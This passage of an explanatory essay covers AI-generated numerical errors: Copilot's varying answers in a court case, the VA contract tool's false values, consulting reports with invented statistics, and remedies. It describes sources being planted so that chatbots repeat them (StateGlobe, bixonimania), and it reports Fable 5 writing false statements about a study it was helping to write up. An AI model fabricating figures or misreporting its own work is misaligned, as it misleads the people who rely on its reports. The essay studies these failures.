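The court then ran its own regeneration test, asking Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 in the fund on 31 December 2004 would have grown to by 31 January 2021. The last column of the table shows the constant yearly growth rate that would produce each answer.

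| Computer | Copilot's answer | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 | 8.65% |
| Second | $948,209.63 | 8.64% |
| Third | A little over $951,000 | About 8.66% |

The first answer also differed from the expert's. The court accepted that the differences were small, but thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence. This objection is fair, because a calculation should give the same result every time. Giving the answers to the cent was also false precision, since the first two were $861 apart.

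Even if the three answers had matched exactly, they could all have been wrong. If the fund had grown by 7.65% a year, the correct figure would have been about $818,000, and all three answers would have been at least $130,000 too high. To find an error like that, someone has to look up the fund's actual returns.

As Goldman points out in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a calculator or spreadsheet is enough for this task:

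final value = $250,000 × (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × (1 + r₃) × …

Each r is the fund's return for one year. Anyone with the same returns will get the same answer, and the opposing party can check every step. Goldman, a law professor, writes that the expert used Copilot to compute the value, while the court describes only a cross-check. Without the prompt, nobody can determine how much of the expert's figure came from Copilot.

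The court also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. In its replies, Copilot recommended checking important matters with experts, which the court took as a sign that the developers knew the program needed supervision. Goldman calls the exercise "a bit of a parlor trick". He has a point, and the three dollar figures are much better evidence than these replies.

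The expert's calculations had larger problems that had nothing to do with AI:

- He started the clock at the end of 2004, but the court found that the trust became responsible for the house only in January 2008.
- He used the Vanguard fund as a stand-in for the trust's real investments. By his own account, the industry's standard method meant going through about 216 investment statements, which he had not done because it cost too much.
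- He left out taxes and the fund's fees, and his damages report ignored the $485,000 that the trust received for the house.
- He had no expertise in property and had looked at no market data for the island, so he couldn't show that anyone would have bought the house earlier.

At a steady 8.65% a year, the three extra years from the wrong start date would add more than $200,000 to the final value, while Copilot's highest and lowest answers were about $3,000 apart. The court calculated from the expert's own tables that the house had earned the trust a net profit of $174,077.76, not much less than the $189,431.61 gain on the trust's other investments.

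The court found the damages calculations unreliable for these reasons before it considered the expert's use of Copilot. It had also found that Susan had not breached her duties, so it didn't need a damages figure, and it denied all of Owen's objections. The result would almost certainly have been the same if the expert had not used Copilot. The case is known mainly for its ruling that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should then hold a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method.

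### Contract values at Veterans Affairs

In June 2025, ProPublica reported that an AI tool for reviewing contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, or about $37.4 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the tool's figure for those was nearly 1,000 times too high.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote the tool for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk ran at the time. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia, who had no experience in health care or government, finished a first version on his second day, using AI to write some of the code.

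ProPublica obtained the tool's code and prompts, which show how it read contracts. The tool sent the first 10,000 characters of a contract, roughly 2,500 words, to an OpenAI model and asked it to pick out details such as the contract number and total value. It then sent the same text again and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Neither answer took account of anything later in the contract. Newer OpenAI models could have read more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

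ProPublica writes that the model "hallucinated" the values, but much of its explanation describes misreading, which produces misattributed values rather than fabricated ones. Some documents were outdated versions of a contract with a misleadingly large amount. Others contained several amounts, and the model picked the wrong one.

Neither kind of misreading fully explains why the same value appeared about 1,100 times. Many contracts may have had the same standard figure on their opening pages, which the model mistook for the contract's value. Or the model may have repeated one number when it found no suitable figure, as the models fine-tuned on financial writing did with "USD 1011 million". The original documents could show which happened. Extracting the values was unnecessary, because a public database of government spending already contained the correct ones.

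The wrong values may have had little to do with which contracts the tool flagged. The prompt mentioned whether prices were reasonable, but nearly all of the model's reasons referred to "direct patient care", and about a third included the claim that VA staff could do the work themselves. In one case, the model had marked every detail as "not found" and still labeled the contract munchable. That contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

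Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. Its press secretary called the work a "commonsense precedent".

It is harder to establish how thorough these reviews were. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in 2025, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters. ProPublica doesn't report whether the same limits applied to the contracts on Lavingia's list.

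The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The cancelled contracts included maintenance of a gene sequencer for cancer research and analysis of blood samples for another study. Days later, ProPublica reported that Democrats on a Senate committee had counted 655 cancelled VA contracts in all. Lawmakers complained that the VA's lists were incomplete and full of errors.

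These numbers don't show that the tool caused any cancellations. The VA had about 76,000 contracts, so 2,000 contracts picked at random would be expected to include about 17 of the 655:

2,000 × 655 / 76,000 ≈ 17

Two dozen is only slightly more than that, but it is a minimum, because ProPublica could count only the cancellations it identified. The true number might be close to what chance would produce, or many times higher. It is unknown whether anyone saw a false $34 million value while deciding on a contract, or whether the correct value would have changed their mind.

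### KPMG and the 55% of chief executives

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* is a series of investigations into reports by large consulting firms. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, so it benefits commercially from finding them. But it publishes many of its comparisons with the original sources for readers to check.

*KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how KPMG withdrew its October 2025 report on customer service and AI agents in June 2026. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the *Financial Times* that the report misdescribed their use of AI. The main problem was false case studies rather than invented statistics.

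GPTZero discusses only one figure in detail. The report cites "KPMG research" for a claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI "as their top investment priority". In a survey that KPMG published the same month, 71% called AI "a top investment priority", up from 64% the year before. GPTZero allows that there may be a good explanation, and the difference in wording could be one. An executive can have several top priorities but only one that ranks above the others, so the first figure should be lower than the second. The 55% may come from a different question or be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show that anyone made it up.

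The report's user numbers for Doctolib, a medical booking service, are also doubtful, but only because they seem to date from 2022 and the company has grown since.

When asked about the report, a KPMG spokesperson said the firm expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources" (Going Concern, *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*). That reply doesn't explain how the errors arose. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the AI system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed, although Constantin writes as if AI's role were established.

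### Other figures in consulting reports

Three other reports or groups of reports contain clearer numerical errors.

| Published by | Figure in the report | What a check found |
|---|---|---|
| EY Canada | $200 billion in unused loyalty points | The cited McKinsey report doesn't exist |
| EY Canada | 72% of loyalty programmes report theft or fraud | Probably from a 2017 survey, but credited to two other sources |
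| EY Canada | Fraud attacks up 89% since 2019 | The likely source covers 2018 to 2019 |
| PwC Middle East | 13 million public charging points in China | The cited source has 3.58 million |
| PwC Middle East | A claim about 60% of US electric car owners | Absent from both cited sources |
| PwC Middle East | 73%, from PwC's survey of chief executives | Absent from the cited article |
| Accenture and IE University | 99.1% accuracy in detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador | The cited study was about African cocoa |

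EY Canada's late-2025 report covered fraud in loyalty schemes such as air miles. GPTZero shows that the report contradicts itself on what its $200 billion figure measures. The summary gives $200 billion as the value of all loyalty points worldwide and says 30% to 50% of them are unused, which would make the unused points worth $60 billion to $100 billion. Page 10 gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would put the total between $400 billion and about $667 billion. A reader could have caught this with simple arithmetic, without access to the sources.

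GPTZero traced the second version to a blog post published six months earlier on a financial technology site. The post claimed that more than $200 billion in points sat idle each year and cited the same non-existent McKinsey report. A person or an AI may therefore have copied the figure and its citation from that post into EY's report. The other version may come from a 2020 *Forbes* article that used the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy", though EY's report cites a different article, which GPTZero couldn't find.

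EY Canada took the report down and said it was reviewing why it had been published, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*. That article misstates the report's figure for unused points as $200 million instead of $200 billion.

The PwC figures come from three of the four Middle East reports that GPTZero examined. PwC's number of Chinese charging points is the most clearly wrong. It is more than three and a half times the number in the source. GPTZero suspects it was confused with a figure of 13 million for electric cars sold in China. This is plausible, but GPTZero found that figure in the 2026 edition of the data, and PwC's report cites the 2025 edition.

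It is less certain that the two percentages were fabricated, because a figure missing from its cited source may still be correct. The 73% supposedly came from PwC's own survey, so PwC might have had a sound number and cited the wrong article for it. GPTZero shows only that the 60% appears in neither of its two cited sources.

According to International Accounting Bulletin's *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*, the *Financial Times* verified GPTZero's findings, and PwC meant these papers to help its partners win consulting work in the Middle East. A potential client might therefore have seen the charging figure while deciding whether to hire the firm. No published account identifies a client who relied on it, though such decisions are rarely public.

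The most recent case involves a farming policy paper that Accenture's African arm produced with IE University. *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (Tech Times UK, November 2026) described errors in the paper. The paper claimed that AI had raised detection of a cocoa disease to 99.1% accuracy in Colombia and Ecuador, but the study it cited concerned Africa. A policymaker in Colombia could have taken this as proof that the technology worked on local farms. The paper had changed what the statistic described, as models sometimes did in the Clarethium test.

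Accenture told the *Financial Times* that it had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. It promised a corrected version. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources and data.

### How strong is the evidence that AI was involved?

Readers can't tell from a wrong number alone whether a person or an AI produced it. People also copy figures from the wrong row, cite articles they haven't read and mix up countries. Singer's mythical numbers and the FBI's counterfeiting estimate were both produced without AI.

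GPTZero relies partly on its own detector, which gave an 84% chance that one of the PwC reports was entirely AI-generated, and 100% when it ignored the references and other closing material. As with a chatbot's confidence scores, readers would need to know how often the detector is right about consulting reports, which are full of formulaic prose even when people write them. GPTZero also treats the investigations as proof that its tools are accurate, but this reasoning is circular wherever the tools supplied the evidence.

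A web address in PwC's report on electric vehicle security ends with a tag naming chatgpt.com as the link's origin. Somebody evidently used ChatGPT to find at least that source, though the tag doesn't show whether ChatGPT wrote any of the report's figures. In the Weber and VA cases, by contrast, the people involved described their own use of AI.

Whether an error came from a model or an analyst matters less to readers of these reports than to the firms. The charging figure is equally wrong whichever of them confused the two charts. But a firm that blames human error may tell staff to proofread more carefully, while a firm that finds a model fabricated statistics has to check every figure the model supplied, including the plausible ones.

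### From report to newspaper to chatbot

A doubtful number is harder to recognise after a well-known firm has published it. More than 60 Australian newspapers carried a *Canberra Times* article that cited EY's loyalty report, and trade publications repeated KPMG's 55%. When GPTZero asked chatbots how long loyalty fraud takes to detect, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity drew on the EY report. GPTZero also asked about vehicle security, and ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini repeated claims from PwC's report on the subject.

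At that point, a regeneration test may no longer help. Someone who asks a chatbot with web search about unused loyalty points could get $200 billion every time, with a link to a large accounting firm. Several newspapers might seem to confirm the figure, but they would all rely on the same report, which may itself rely on a blog post that cites a non-existent source.

A chatbot can repeat a figure as soon as a search engine has indexed the page. If the firm removes the report from its website, the newspaper articles remain, but readers who follow a link to the report can no longer see what it cited.

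### A probability at the bedside

None of these cases involves a patient, so they can't show how accurate models' diagnostic probabilities are or what doctors do when they see one. Medicine does have a feature that could make an unsourced number unusually hard to spot, which is that doctors often combine a first estimate of risk with a test result. The standard formula uses odds, which are the probability that a patient has the disease divided by the probability that they don't:

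odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much the result should change the estimate. Researchers can establish it by studying many patients, so this part of the calculation may be based on excellent evidence.

In an invented example, a doctor asks a chatbot how likely it is that a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung. It gives 5%, but when the doctor pastes the same notes into a new conversation, it gives 20%. Suppose a negative test has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and a positive test 2.

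| Chatbot's estimate | Risk after a negative test | Risk after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 33% |

If the hospital scans everyone with a risk above 2%, a patient with a negative test would get a scan in one case and go home in the other. The patient's notes might record "2.4% after testing", which looks like a result from a validated test and doesn't show that the figure was calculated from the unsupported 20%.

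Repeating the question would show that the chatbot's estimate in this example is unstable. To test its accuracy, researchers would have to follow many patients and compare the chatbot's probabilities with the final diagnoses. They would need a separate experiment to test whether doctors change their own estimates after seeing the chatbot's, and whether their decisions improve as a result.

### Harm and errors caught in time

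In the Weber case, the court caught the problem before the number could affect anyone's money. Owen still paid for an unsuccessful claim, including $25,117.50 from a trust distribution for the expert. But that fee covered all of the expert's work, and the claim failed for other reasons.

The VA's contract cancellations may have harmed veterans, but the reporting doesn't link that harm to the false values. At a forum in June 2025, Benjamin Ambrose said he had worked under a cancelled contract to fix errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from getting benefits. He said nobody was left at the VA to do this work, and some veterans were "being locked out forever". The VA denied that its cancellations would harm veterans. Even if Ambrose is right, ProPublica doesn't report that the tool had flagged this contract or overstated its value. Lavingia claimed that staff corrected the values.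 If so, the error was caught in time, but this is only his account of what other people did.

Nobody caught the consulting firms' figures before they reached the public, and KPMG's report was available for about eight months. The documented damage is to the firms' reputations and to the accuracy of sources that repeated their claims. A company might have used EY's $200 billion figure to budget for fraud protection, or a ministry might have used PwC's 13 million figure to plan charging stations, but neither decision would leave a public record.

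All of these errors are known because someone had a reason to check and the material to do it. Owen's expert had to answer questions under oath. A source gave ProPublica the VA tool's code and the contracts the tool had flagged. GPTZero had software to sell, and the reports it checked were public and had citations it could follow. A figure in a private memo or a chatbot conversation seldom gets such scrutiny, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how common the problem is.

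The known cases are also skewed towards particular kinds of error. GPTZero searches for suspicious citations and then examines the claims attached to them. This method would be much less likely to flag a report that gave an invented percentage without a citation if all its citations were genuine.

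## Requiring a source, supplying data or declining to give a figure

GPTZero and ProPublica checked figures that people had already published or used. Developers can also try to keep unsupported figures out of answers by giving the model data to copy from, making it show where each figure came from, or letting it decline to answer.

### Supplying the data

The simplest remedy is to paste the relevant report or table into the prompt. A model is much more likely to repeat a figure that appears in the prompt, and so less likely to make one up. Clarethium repeated its tests with the same topics, models and instructions, but included up to 4 kilobytes of source text (roughly 4,000 characters) in the prompt.

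| Prompt | No source text: figures that changed between runs | With source text: figures not found in it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.8% | 1.7% |
| Moderately structured | 78.4% | 2.6% |
| Demanding evidence and sources | 90.7% | 3.4% |

The two columns measure different things, so the difference between them isn't the size of the effect. A smaller comparison of 30 documents is fairer because it used the regeneration test both with and without source text. Between runs, 71.6% of the figures changed without source text and 6.7% changed with it. Some of the 6.7% may be real figures that the model took from the source in one run and left out in another.

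The wording of the instruction also mattered. When the author told models to use only numbers from the source, 1.6% of their figures were unsupported, compared with 7.7% when the author told them to flag unsourced numbers. The recommended wording also tells the model to make its point without a number if the source has none, which gives it an alternative to inventing one.

Like Clarethium's earlier results, these come from one practitioner and nobody else has replicated them. The 1.7% in the table comes from the author's own verification, but a program that matched numbers against the source text found between 2% and 10%. The fivefold advantage of "use only" is therefore uncertain, although the instruction is easy to add. The author didn't test longer sources or sources that contradict each other.

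People may not notice that supplying source text has improved an answer. In a blinded comparison, an expert in the subject rated answers written with and without source text as equally good. In some cases the expert trusted the answer written without it more, because that answer cited more sources and gave more specific numbers. Someone still has to check the figures against the source.

### Fetching figures and running code

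Users often don't have the right table to paste, but an AI agent can write a short program that requests the data from an official database. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) sets 30 tasks of this kind, using seven datasets from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The researchers saved copies of the datasets on 31 August 2026 and calculated the correct answers from those, so later revisions can't make a right answer wrong.

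Only seven of the tasks are simple lookups. Another 17 require a calculation or a ranking, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. The other four depend on choosing the right concept, which is easy to get wrong with official data. If a task asks for GDP at current prices, which includes inflation, an agent that picks the inflation-adjusted series will return a genuine Eurostat figure for the wrong quantity, and its program will run without an error message. Unlike most real requests, each task names the dataset to use, which makes it easier.

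Running code prevents most arithmetic errors, as the addition tests described earlier showed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't help if the inputs are wrong. When GPT-5 estimated US output, it multiplied correctly but applied an annual growth rate to a single quarter.

A model can also retrieve the right record and then write a different number. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a check for this. Solatorio works at the World Bank, whose database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. The check has four steps:

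1. The system retrieves the record, which contains an identifier, the indicator, the country, the year, the value and the unit.
2. The model writes its answer and attaches the record's identifier to the figure.
3. A separate program compares the figure with the record, using a rule chosen in advance.
4. The screen shows a verification mark next to the figure if it passes and a warning if it fails. A figure without an identifier gets no mark, even if it is correct.

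The rule determines how much the model may simplify. Suppose it writes 6% and attaches the right identifier.

| Rule | What it requires | Does 6% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The figure equals 5.7 | No |
| Rounded to a whole number | Both figures round to the same whole number | Yes |
| Approximate, within 10% | The figure is between 5.13 and 6.27, with a word such as "about" | Only as "about 6%" |

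Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses and looser rules for journalism. The paper's rounding rule is looser than it looks, since it would accept 6.4% as a match for 5.7% because both round to 6.

The model can't mark its own figures by writing "verified", because only the separate program can add a mark. Solatorio proves that a figure without a matching record never gets a mark. The proof covers only the figure, so if the model put the Philippine 5.7% in a sentence about Vietnam, the number would still match its record and keep its mark. Solatorio warns that users may take the marks as a guarantee of the whole answer. A model that often omits identifiers will also leave many correct figures unmarked and make the system look unreliable.

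### From a figure to a passage

Most professional questions draw on documents rather than a tidy database. For these, Sánchez, whose test of six commercial models on invented finance and insurance documents was described earlier, proposes claim-level "receipts". A receipt records the source of a single claim rather than a whole answer, using a pointer that someone else can check against a saved file. This differs from a citation, which is a pointer the model supplies and which may not lead to support for the claim.

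One type of question in the test asks whether a fund may buy more of something it already owns. In an invented version, the fund wants to buy another $4 million of a company's bonds, and the model answers that it can buy at most $3 million. The receipt would look like this:

| Part of the claim | Document | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| The fund is worth $240 million | July month-end report | Page 2, "Net asset value" |
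| No company may exceed 5% of the fund | Investment mandate, in force since 1 March | Clause 4.2 |
| The fund already holds $9 million | Position list, 31 July | Row for the company |

A reviewer can open the three passages and redo the calculation. The limit is 5% of $240 million, or $12 million, which leaves $3 million. If the model had used an expired mandate with a 10% limit, it would have answered $15 million and still cited a real clause containing a real number. The reviewer could spot that mistake from the receipt only if it showed which version of the mandate applied on the day.

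Sánchez used the same method for the paper's own results. A ledger of 420 entries links the measured figures in the paper's tables to specific locations in files, and a program confirmed that all 420 matched. This shows that Sánchez copied the automatic grader's results correctly, but the grader had marked some right answers wrong.

Checking each claim separately matters because accurate figures can appear next to invented explanations. While Sánchez was preparing the paper with Fable 5's help, the model produced correct tables of results along with three false statements about the study, including one about what a particular script did. A reader who checked only the tables would have missed these errors. When challenged, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single incident, and the admission is no better evidence of how the model works than its other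 explanations.

A citation is also useless to someone who can't access the source. A bank's client, for example, may get a precise reference to an internal file that they can't open.

### Evidence buried among other files

The models in Sánchez's test had to list their evidence files with every answer, and they could search the files and run code. Even when the folder held only the relevant documents, the grader still marked between 11% and 17% of each model's answers wrong. Adding many other documents made the results worse.

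| Model | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: buried | Cost per right answer: clean | Cost per right answer: buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | $0.06 | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | $0.11 | $0.59 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | $0.40 | $0.61 |
| Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | $0.12 | $0.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | $0.17 | $0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | $0.18 | $1.20 |

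Accuracy fell for all six models, but with only 41 questions, some of the drops could be due to chance. After Sánchez removed two defective questions, only the drops for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro were clearly larger than zero. The increase in effort was more consistent, with every model searching more and five of the six costing about five to seven times as much per right answer.

The number of linked lookups in a question affected accuracy more than the extra files did. When the evidence was buried among those files, the models answered at least 92% of two-lookup questions correctly, but only 38% to 71% of five-lookup questions. Sánchez assigned the lookup counts when designing the questions and hasn't shown that the questions can't be answered with fewer lookups.

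Fable 5 reached its search limit in 55% of the buried runs and had to answer with whatever it had found. It was right in 72% of those cases, and in 87% of the cases where it answered before reaching the limit. A person who ran out of time to search might reasonably have said so instead of giving an answer.

Asking another company's model to check the answer would help less than it seems, because the six models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their results averaged 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional regrading.

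### When the source is invented

A citation can show that a figure came from a particular document, but that document's author may have made it up. In *Zombie Stats*, Grenfell (2026) asked five AI assistants 200 questions with numerical answers, then traced 1,285 statistics from the replies through their citations. Fewer than half led to a study that reported the same statistic. All five assistants stated that 44% of salespeople give up after one follow-up attempt, but Grenfell could find no study to support this. Grenfell's employer, Trakkr, sells a service that tracks how brands appear in AI answers.

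One experiment shows how cheaply someone can supply such sources. In *Publish stats, get cited*, Yesilyurt (2026) describes using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 50,000 pages of statistics in one day in March 2026. The pages covered online marketing, social media and e-commerce in 200 countries. He published them, unchecked, on a new website, StateGlobe, at a cost of about $30.

Google listed almost the whole site within a week, then nearly stopped showing it after two updates to its search engine, but ChatGPT kept using it. In the 30 days before Yesilyurt's October post, the site received about 72,000 requests from the program ChatGPT uses to open web pages while answering a user. More than 330 other sites linked to StateGlobe, including Shopify's and DHL's. In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), a French version of his account, Yesilyurt adds that the figures had reached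 an academic paper, an Indian business publication and an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group.

Each step makes the number look better supported. GPT-4.1 makes up a percentage, StateGlobe publishes it on a dated page, and ChatGPT links to that page. After a bank analyst copies the number into a research note, the next chatbot can cite the bank. Each citation can be genuine, so the made-up number would pass a check that traces it back only one step.

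Yesilyurt has a commercial interest in the result. Since June 2026 he has worked for Peec AI, which helps companies appear in AI answers. *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Yesilyurt's post ends with advice on getting real statistics cited, that outsiders can't check his measurements, and that he doesn't identify the academic paper. The 72,000 requests show that ChatGPT opened the pages, but it may not have repeated their figures each time. Yesilyurt calls every statistic fake, but nobody checked, so GPT-4.1 may have reproduced some real ones.

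*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who posted invented material on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited a made-up concept within a week, but most of the other planted topics did not appear. The concept may have been cited because it was newly invented and had no genuine pages to compete with.

The same may be true of bixonimania, an eye condition invented by the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in early 2024 they published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post unreviewed work. In the papers, the team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is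 made up."

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. The search tool Perplexity soon gave prevalence rates as well, according to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, which quotes a figure of 1 in 90,000 people. The figure could come from the planted texts, or a model could have made it up. Either way, it has no basis, because nobody has the disease.

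Osmanovic Thunström thinks bixonimania got into the models through the web pages that companies collect for training. Chatbots were describing it within weeks, though, which is very fast for retraining, so some of them may have found the pages by searching. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says that when she described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

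A peer-reviewed article then cited one of the fake papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström believes made it more credible to the models. Tangermann writes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal published a retraction notice after a *Nature* reporter contacted it. ChatGPT told *Nature* that the condition was probably made up, but said a few days later that it was real.

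Cornelißen suggests that developers give their systems a list of trusted sources. A list limited to statistical offices would exclude StateGlobe, and one limited to reviewed journals would exclude the fake preprints but not the article that cited them. A strict list also leaves many questions without a source. If no register or survey covers bakery closures in Ghent, the system has to estimate the rate or decline to give one.

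### When it pays to decline

Under ordinary grading, a guess can only gain points. Kalai and colleagues, who made that criticism, propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting points for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

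This is positive only if p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% likely to be right | Average score if 95% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 point | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 points | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 points | −3 | 0.5 |

The model in the earlier example had a 5% chance of guessing a statistic correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, it would lose 90 points over 100 guesses instead of earning 5. The threshold can also vary with the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong quiz answer.

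The rule works only if the model's confidence is at least a rough guide to whether its answer is right. Sánchez's published results allow a rough estimate of the effect of a 0.9 threshold on clean documents. Fable 5 got 110 answers right and 13 wrong, so answering everything would have scored 110 − 13 × 9 = −7 points. If it had declined whenever its stated confidence was below 90%, it would have given 92 right answers and 5 wrong ones, scoring 47 points.

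GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence every time, so the same policy would never have made it decline. With 102 right answers and 21 wrong, it would have scored −87. The policy was also less useful for Fable 5 when the evidence was buried. Of its 81 answers with at least 90% confidence, 9 were wrong, for a score of −9. Training for calibrated confidence, described earlier, would therefore have to come before or alongside the penalty. The grader's errors make all these scores too low, though, and a model trained under the rule might state its confidence differently.

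Developers' guidelines favour admitting ignorance over bluffing. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rank outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's ranking doesn't set how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which determines the confidence threshold for answering.

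### The cost of refusing

A refusal avoids a fabricated number, but the user may still need an estimate. Someone planning a bicycle workshop has to assume some level of demand. If the chatbot won't estimate it, the planner will guess or ask a less careful chatbot. The forecasting experiment described earlier supports this objection to refusing, since even the deliberately biased assistant reduced people's errors on average.

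The penalty rule also fits some questions better than others. A treaty date is either right or wrong, but an estimate of 2.1% for a mortgage rate that is really 2.3% would be good enough for many purposes. Penalizing that estimate as an error would push models to decline questions they could usefully answer.

One alternative is to give a range and show the assumptions behind it. Suppose the planner asks how many repairs a town of 100,000 people needs each year. A model without data could answer like this (the figures are invented):

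| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles in regular use | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Workshop repairs per bicycle per year | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repairs per year | 20,000 | 60,000 |

The range is wide, but the planner can improve it. If the town council has counted 45,000 bicycles, the planner can replace the first row and get a new range of 22,500 to 45,000 repairs. The planner couldn't do this with a bare estimate of "about 38,000 repairs" because it includes no inputs to correct.

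Tests could reward honest ranges as well. A standard scoring method for ranges, where lower is better, is

score = width of range + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true value

The distance is 0 if the true value is inside the range, and α is the probability that it falls outside, so α is 0.2 for an 80% range. If the true mortgage rate is 2.3%, a range of 1% to 4% scores 3. A range of 2.0% to 2.2% just misses and scores 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2, but a range of 5.0% to 5.2% scores 0.2 + 10 × 2.7 = 27.2. A model that has a roughly accurate estimate gains by giving a narrow range, while one that is guessing risks a heavy penalty if it does the same.

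A model can show its assumptions without having a source for them. If it made up inputs such as the number of repairs per bicycle, the table contains several fabricated numbers instead of one, and the layout may make them look researched. In the sports experiments, adding a range made people slightly more likely to follow advice, even when the advice was random. The model therefore needs to give a source for each assumption or label it as a guess, so that the planner knows to look for a bicycle count before relying on the total.

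## Changing how people and institutions handle the number

Labelling an assumption as a guess helps only if readers treat it differently from a measurement. Researchers have tested several ways to make people more careful with AI advice. Courts and professional bodies instead set rules about what someone must show before others rely on a figure.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

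*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three measures in an experiment with 400 people. Two of the questions asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar (the answers were 403 and 856). Participants wrote down an estimate, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for coming within 10%. The researchers had adjusted the advice to range from far too low to far too high.

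One group saw plain advice, which gave a number and a short explanation. A second group also saw a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned lower probabilities, using red for tokens below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group saw the explanation without its final step, so they had to do the last calculation themselves to get the recommended number.

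A measure can make people rely on AI less without making them rely on it at the right times. If they simply follow half as much of everything, they avoid some bad numbers but lose good ones too. Bo and colleagues therefore separated advice that would improve a person's estimate (helpful) from advice that wouldn't (harmful), and calculated

ratio = share of helpful advice followed / share of harmful advice followed

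A ratio of 1 means people followed both kinds of advice equally often. In this table, following advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

| Version of the advice | Helpful advice followed | Harmful advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| With disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |
| Answer only implied | 45% | 45% | 1.01 |

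None of the changes in the ratio was statistically significant. Leaving the answer unstated did make people follow harmful advice less often (p = 0.007), but they also followed helpful advice much less often, with a drop from 80% to 45%. The reported p-value for that drop, 0.17, may be a misprint, because a smaller drop, from 91% to 67%, was highly significant when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice.

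A stricter count included only people who adopted the number almost completely. By that count, the disclaimer reduced the rate of following harmful advice from 32% to 21%, and highlighting reduced the rate of following helpful advice from 47% to 30%. Both results were statistically significant, but the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for this, so either result could be due to chance.

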